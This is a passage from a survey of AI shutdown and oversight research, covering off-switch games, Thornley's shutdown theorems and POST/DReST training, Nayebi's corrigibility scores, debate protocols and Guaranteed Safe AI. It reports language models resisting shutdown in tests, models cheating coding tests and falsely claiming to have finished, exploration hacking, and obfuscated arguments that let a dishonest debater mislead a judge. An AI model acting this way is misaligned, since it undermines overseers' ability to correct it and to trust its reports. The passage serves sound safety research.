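A proposal to detect such mistakes has a similar weakness. The agent follows orders for a while, checks how well its model predicts them, and acts on its own only if the predictions are accurate. Carey imagines an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and then chooses the bad action every time.

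Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. He suggests a small module, simple enough to verify formally, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the agent. The agent would also need some incentive to keep the module, even when the agent's goals are wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not give one.

A correct model and a perfectly rational human are still not enough if the agent and the human know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth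 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average value of running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average value overall is then 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. An AI that shares the person's goals exactly therefore bypasses the off switch half the time.

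If the AI could tell the person which kind of code it had, always asking would be worth 2 and the problem would disappear. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. But in some games, partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or allowing limited communication, make the AI defer less often.

Their model also assumes that asking does not reduce the agent's payoff. In the earlier example with payoffs of +10 and −10, an agent would act without permission if asking a perfect human reduced its payoff by more than 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with an agent that learns from its rewards when to ask and when to act.

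### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would leave a shutdown button alone. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six conditions for the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
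- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between results it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can reduce this to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects when the button isn't pressed, the third condition means it prefers the 10% chance. The last condition ensures it has no objection to the tampering itself, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it tries to cause one.

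The theorem applies to every agent except one with no preference either way. Exact indifference is fragile, because an agent that likes being switched off as much as packing 100 boxes will prefer packing 101 boxes to either. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of shutdown rules for AI, summarises the theorems as a trade-off in which useful agents need to distinguish between options and be patient, but both qualities can strengthen the incentive to manipulate the button.

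A more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate its shutdown button, as Thornley explains in an abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose an agent packs one box an hour and values each box at a fraction γ of the one before. All its future boxes are then worth γ/(1 − γ) boxes now. If tampering reduces the chance of an immediate shutdown from 50% to 10%, the agent will sacrifice up to 0.4 boxes for it when γ is 0.5, but up to 39.6 boxes when γ is 0.99.

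Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but disputes what it implies about catastrophic risk. The theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request can change what the agent does. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something foul on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to tampering after such a request, which would violate the last condition. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering, or to do what people want in every case. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of this and still stop when someone warns it of a catastrophe.

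This reply depends on the agent roughly understanding what people want. Carey's agent with the sign error continues despite the same request. The disagreement is therefore partly about how badly a capable agent might misunderstand human preferences, which the theorems don't address.

Experiments don't settle this either. Thorstad describes a test in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Separately, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. None of the models was doing anything harmful when the shutdown came, so the tests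 are weak evidence of how an agent with a dangerous goal would behave.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution is to give agents incomplete preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer one of them once it is slightly improved, but an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference. For example, a person may have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and still have none after the law firm offers an extra £100.

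*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers packing nine boxes in a week to packing eight in a week, but has no preference between packing nine in a week and three in a day. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

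Suppose an agent will shut down after either a day or a week, with equal probability. It can raise the chance of running for a week to 90% by giving up one box.

| | Boxes in a day | Boxes in a week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Resist shutdown | 2 | 8 | 7.4 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting has the higher average. A POST agent compares the two rows separately at each length and finds that resisting is worse at both lengths, so it does not interfere with the shutdown button.

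Incomplete preferences might lead an agent to make foolish sequences of choices. An agent could swap a week with nine boxes for a day with three, then swap that for a week with eight. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley answers that it would have the same trouble as people in getting those agents to do what it wanted. It also wouldn't give anything up to keep them secret, so people would probably notice them. People could then train the original agent not to build them, which is easier than training it against every possible form of resistance.

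The protection applies only when resisting shutdown requires the agent to give something up. A POST agent would reuse the parts of its shutdown button if doing so let it pack one more box, whether it ran for a day or a week. Carey found the same weakness in simple utility indifference.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. If an agent could safely keep working and pack 1,000 boxes instead of one, people would usually want it to. An agent trained to choose at random between the shorter and longer runs would pack about 500 on average. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more productive.

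### Training agents to choose at random

The training method, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. In a simplified version, an agent plays a game several times. Its reward for each game is the share of the available coins it collects, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier game of the same length. After three long games and one short one, its reward can be at most 0.73 for another long game and 0.9 for another short one. The agent therefore gets more reward by mixing lengths than by always choosing the same one, and it still gains by collecting as many coins as possible in each game.

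In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay the end of the game. They measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses every game length equally often, and usefulness, which is the share of available coins the agent collects for the length it chooses. The agents scored well on both.

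This definition of usefulness does not count the loss that Thorstad describes. An agent that collects the only coin in a short game scores 100%, even if it could have collected 1,000 in a longer one. Cullen and colleagues, who continued this work, acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, found that the agents also did well in grid worlds they hadn't trained on, scoring 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. They then trained two language models, versions of Qwen and Llama, and tested them in a new setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

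| Result in the new setting | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

As Cullen and colleagues say, this is early evidence that the method could work on more advanced agents. But the trained models still had an average probability of 23% or 30% of paying to influence their shutdown. A system that sampled its choices from those probabilities would be far from reliable, although one that always took its most likely option would almost never interfere.

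The method also depends on agents being able to choose at random. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), even leading language models are bad at this. Models asked to write multiple-choice questions, for example, made C the correct answer far too often. This finding doesn't refute DReST, which trains agents directly to choose at random, but the trained ability might not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

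### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to make obedience so valuable that no task can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explores utilities in which some values are infinitely more important than others. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead weights the values with ordinary numbers that are far apart.

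Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, called utility heads, and adds them up with different weights:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
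4. Low impact: a penalty between 0 and 1 for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task: the ordinary reward, which must lie between −B and B.

If B = 1 and the smallest penalty for a high-impact action is 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agent that acts without permission loses 14 points on deference. It could gain at most 13 elsewhere (8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task), so it always waits. Nayebi proves in a similar way that the agent tells the truth and avoids high-impact actions in a single-decision version of Garber and colleagues' game.

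This agent defers even to a human who makes many mistakes, unlike the agent in the original off-switch game. In the earlier example, with p = 0.45, it would accept an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 it could get by acting alone. It also has to ask before every action, which would be impractical for an agent that takes thousands of small steps.

Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent's plan is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves every request. The agent therefore carries out the worse option while meeting all the requirements. Truthfulness doesn't guarantee a good result either. Among the true statements with low impact, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected task score. If that score is wrong, the agent may mention only the facts most likely to get approval.

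Nayebi's score for switch access counts every switch as working, even one with a cut wire. Nayebi defines a switch as working if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but the definition of a shutdown state includes any state that pressing the switch leads to. The penalty is therefore always zero. The theorem still holds because its proof relies on the agent waiting and assumes that waiting never disables the switch. Defining a shutdown state as one where the machine is off would fix the score, but the proof would then have to cover cases where the human approves an action without realising that it damages the switch.

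### Learned scores and longer tasks

A real system would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of disobeying, lying or taking a high-impact action in a single decision is at most

(e₁ + 4e₂) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where e₁ measures how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, e₂ is the largest error in the learned total score, and the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If e₁ and e₂ are both 0.01, the probability is at most 12%.

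The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. If the deference score is wrong by 2 in one situation in a million, its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the largest error in the total score is 14 and the bound becomes useless. Testing can't rule out such a rare error, and an agent that searches for high scores may find it, as the previous section showed for reward models.

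The theorem for longer tasks has a much stricter condition. Here γ is again the value of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Each safety margin must exceed the most the agent could gain later by misbehaving now, which is

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ)

where the αs are the weights in order. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights exist when γ is below 1/3, or less in some cases. But Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. Combining all the conditions lowers the limit to 1/11. The theorem therefore covers only agents that place almost no value on anything more than a step or two ahead.

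For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping each step's reward to a fixed range. If the range is the same at every step, this can't extend the argument to γ = 1/2 or above, because the possible later gain is then at least as large as the biggest possible loss now.

Nayebi also gives a condition under which the human does at least as well over several steps as by shutting the agent down immediately. When the agent behaves properly, its expected task score must be at least B at every step. Since B is also the highest possible score, the agent would have to score perfectly every time, and the formula would then allow no error in what the agent had learned.

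### What the guarantee leaves out after an attack

These proofs apply only while the agent keeps its five scores. Nayebi accepts that an attacker could overwrite them, and proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. This follows from the halting problem, in which no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *The Law of Stop* argues that if nobody can ensure obedience from inside an agent, regulators should rely on limits to what it may do and on outside controls that don't need its cooperation.

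Nayebi proposes instead to check an agent for a limited number of steps. He states that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. If this were true, there would also be a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem that Katz and colleagues used. An agent could pick random true-or-false values and break the rules only if those values satisfied a particular 3-SAT formula. Its probability of a violation would then be zero exactly when the formula had no solution.

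Sampling can still show that violations are rare. If 3,000 independent runs contain none, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But this estimate applies only to situations like those tested, and an attacker could program the agent to behave well until the test is over.

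## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

The off-switch game helps only if the human can recognise a bad plan. Some plans, such as a large change to a company's software, are too complicated for a person to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems for such tasks by having two of them argue about the answer while a less capable human judge decides which one wins.

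### How the game works

Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out other topics, such as beaches and the weather, on the assumption that both systems choose their strongest points. Alice would lose the debate by switching to Hawaii halfway through.

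The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Why a limited judge could settle hard questions

Complexity theory gives one reason for optimism. Replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice can supply a proof for the program to check, it can settle any problem in NP, the class described earlier. If Bob can reply, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that wins against every reply. More turns give a longer formula:

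there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts

Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements and Bob the even-numbered ones. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

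Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a standard result turns every PSPACE problem into a quantified Boolean formula, which is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one for Alice to split next.

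| Range | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four rounds, the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, 300 rounds would be enough, although there are about 10⁹⁰ such numbers.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which half contains the false count. With 300 binary digits, working that out would take about 10⁴⁵ steps by the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

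"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose the six. Accuracy rose only to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit at the start. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the game easier for the honest one than a debate in words.

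### Obfuscated arguments

Bob may be unable to find the false claim. Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the answer is wrong, but he can tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance.

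Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. The judge can't simply reject every long argument in which Bob suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about 1,000 true steps. An argument whose conclusion holds despite a few errors is easier to check. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, 30 random checks would find a false step in a failing argument about 96% of the time.

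Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and that the opponent's failure to find the flaw therefore means little.

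The problem of obfuscated arguments was harder to dismiss in Barnes and Christiano's experiments with people, who debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), these questions came largely from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes and Christiano first fixed several other problems. For example, they added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous word meant. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later debate. In theory, it also extends debate beyond PSPACE if the debaters are unlimited. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

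To hide the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer, a debater can support the answer with a claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and then repeat this many times. An example in pure logic shows why this works. Let F be a false conclusion and B a statement that neither debater can settle. The debater defending F replaces it with two steps, "F or B" and "F or not B", which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but neither debater can tell which without settling B. Splitting each step again with a new statement gives four steps, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which exactly one is false.

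Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. Two of them already had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side. Experts often know things from experience that they can't easily turn into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can use debate to support only conclusions whose arguments they could have checked in full.

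### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and give a protocol that works within it:

1. Alice writes out every step of the argument, including a prediction of what people would say wherever it depends on human judgement.
2. Bob names a step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

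An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice here, because Bob can check all 1,000 steps. According to the theorem, for an argument of T steps, the honest debater wins with work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

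That version assumes that people always give the same answer to a question. In a second version, Alice predicts the probability of each answer. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes one study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

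This version needs the new assumption that if every probability of a human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most Kε. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K². If a conclusion requires 1,000 separate judgements to be "yes", K can be about 1,000 and K² about a million, so the protocol saves no work.

The number of human answers needed can also be impractically large when K is small. With the constants in the printed protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step at K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean with different constants, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer answers.

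Two problems with debate remain unsolved. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people can follow may be too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. People may also give consistently wrong answers to some questions. For computations that also rely on outside answers, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents efficient protocols that need one AI system instead of two debaters.

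### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that examine only part of an argument, but they no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate.
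2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Human judgement then takes the place of Bob's new probabilities in the scoring.

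In the argument with one false step in 1,000, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0. Alice splits the argument into two halves, and Bob answers that exactly one contains the flaw, with a 50% chance for each. Alice picks a half and splits it, and Bob gives each quarter a 75% chance of being sound, which is consistent with 50% for the half. After about ten splits, one step is left, and Bob gives it about a 99.9% chance of being true. A person checks the step and almost always finds it true. Bob's probability was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

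However, if Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can give exactly the same probabilities, and Alice again gains very little in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

For example, suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. The probability of that is at most 3ε, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion instead needed all nine subclaims to be true, ρ would be 9.

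The theorem shows that if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average reward to that amount multiplied by Alice's share of correct answers, plus a small error. Correct answers therefore lead to a higher reward. Over three rounds, the honest reward is 1/81 when ρ is 3 and 1/6,561 when ρ is 9. When the reward is smaller, it takes more training debates to detect the advantage of honesty.

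The protocol does no better than random checking on arguments in which every step matters, because ρ is then as large as the number of subclaims. Most mathematical proofs are of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them in Lean instead. They describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe, since an honest Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable. However, the protocol also rejects some true arguments.

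The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists, but training may not find it. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so people can run it only on questions they can already answer. The limit on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split, and with nine studies this factor is about 134 million. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice can still win with a wrong answer to a particular one.

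An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected the definition. The revised paper of July 2026 contains the new proof.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. The main danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

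The sketch has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers most of the time, continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use, and a few errors can't cause a disaster. The table lists some of the premises behind these claims.

| Premise | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Efficient debaters can reach the game's equilibrium, where neither can do much better | Proof |
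| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof |
| Training has settled down | Measurements of how much further training helps |
| The debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | No reliable method yet |
| Small errors rarely change the conclusion | Left blank |
| People have little systematic bias when they judge the final claims | Trial debates |
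| A model that stands in for the human judges imitates them faithfully | Tests of its ability to deceive |
| Sabotage would take many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks |

Most of these premises are empirical, so a better theorem about debate would not establish them. A system might, for example, deliberately avoid good counterarguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe it as a major gap. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

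The last step also needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions in the same run. The average run has only ten, but an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would have the same error rate. Continued training might stop the agent partway through the fifth run, but the average alone doesn't rule out sabotage.

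*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been developed. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate helps judges. On reading-comprehension questions about stories, one study found no significant benefit from debate, while a second, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that it made judges more accurate on questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the explanations offered for the difference are that judges in the second study couldn't read any of the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate.

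Buhl and colleagues observe that, in experiments, debate had mostly helped when debaters had information that the judge lacked, and that this benefit hadn't extended to cases where the information gap was smaller. This limits what the experiments show about supervising advanced AI, whose main advantage over its judge may be better reasoning. A debater can prove a point about a story by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen, but may have no similar way to prove that a difficult inference is correct.

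*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, and some of the set-ups combined the opinions of several judges. As the title indicates, debate helped people to correct their judgements. The results for language models were mixed:

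| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |

Neither result is strong evidence on its own. In 40 experiments where debate had no effect, about two would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and the p-value for Claude Sonnet 4's decline is above that threshold. The results also come from only ten topics, and both judges are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The mixed results still matter for the safety case, which relies on a model to replace human judges during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges.

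### Errors that people share

The theorems about debate define the correct answer as the one that human judgement would support if people could examine the whole argument. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, a wrong answer can meet this definition. A better debate protocol that kept the same definition would still have this specification gap.

Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases don't. Training may make these biases matter more, because even if people misjudge only one claim in a hundred, a debater can learn which claims those are and build its arguments around them.

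In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to plans for using AI agents to do alignment research. Under such a plan, each generation of agents helps judge whether the next is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but false safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Irving, who helped invent debate, is a co-author.

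One argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Agents trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of those mistakes may be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

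Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models make more errors on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many current errors of this kind, so the figures don't show that undetectable errors are common. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check.

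Correct papers can also lead to a wrong assessment if they share a weakness, just as several safety techniques can fail under the same conditions. For example, if ten papers find a new model safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols don't handle this well, because they break a question into a deductive argument whose parts are easy to recombine. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, since Bob can state that several subclaims are likely to be wrong together. But it needs a fixed rule for drawing a conclusion from true-or-false answers about the subclaims, and nobody has such a rule for weighing a large body of research.

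Joe Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view in an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and that people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. A commenter on the essay objects that developers can check progress in AI capabilities against objective measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only with fallible human judgement.

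Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its mistakes, as physics did when it abandoned the luminiferous aether, the medium once thought to carry light waves. But that correction took repeated experiments, and a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. Carlsmith's optimism therefore applies better to research whose errors would show up in safe experiments than to the final judgement that a system more capable than any tested before is safe to release.

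To measure the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't. Researchers could then see whether debate brings the non-experts closer to the experts' answers. These tests could reveal biases that only non-experts have, but not biases that experts share, because the experts' answers would reflect them too.

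## Guaranteed Safe AI and machine-checked software

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, relies on mathematics in place of the human judge who makes the final decision in every form of debate. Above some level of risk, developers would have to give a quantitative guarantee about their system's effects on the world.

The guarantee has three parts:

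- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes. The robustness properties described earlier relate only a network's inputs to its outputs. A proof that a medical chatbot never harms a patient would also need a model of what patients do with its advice.

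Dalrymple and his co-authors rank different kinds of world model and specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models from scientists | Ordinary language, which an AI interprets |
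| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics | Formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that an AI writes and people audit part by part |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties |
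| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

By this ranking, reinforcement learning from human feedback has a level 1 specification, and the rule that two aircraft must stay a certain distance apart is at level 3. A system can also satisfy a specification completely, which is not true of most rewards. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by optimizing further, so it has less incentive to find errors in the specification.

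The verifier's result can vary in strength too. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. An estimate of that limit is weaker still. It becomes accurate as the verifier does more computation, but may be wrong when someone stops the verifier.

### A bound that depends on the world model

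A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how doubt about the world model affects the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to that model, then the system is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose someone proves that a warehouse robot never hits anyone, using a model with a one in a million chance of being wrong in any given second. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so the robot gets through it safely with a probability of at least 97.2%. If the proof also allows a 1% chance of harm during the shift when the model is right, the total chance of harm is at most 3.8%. Over 250 shifts, even the original proof, without that allowance, guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.07%. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the model's chance of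 being wrong in any given second would have to be about one in 700 million.

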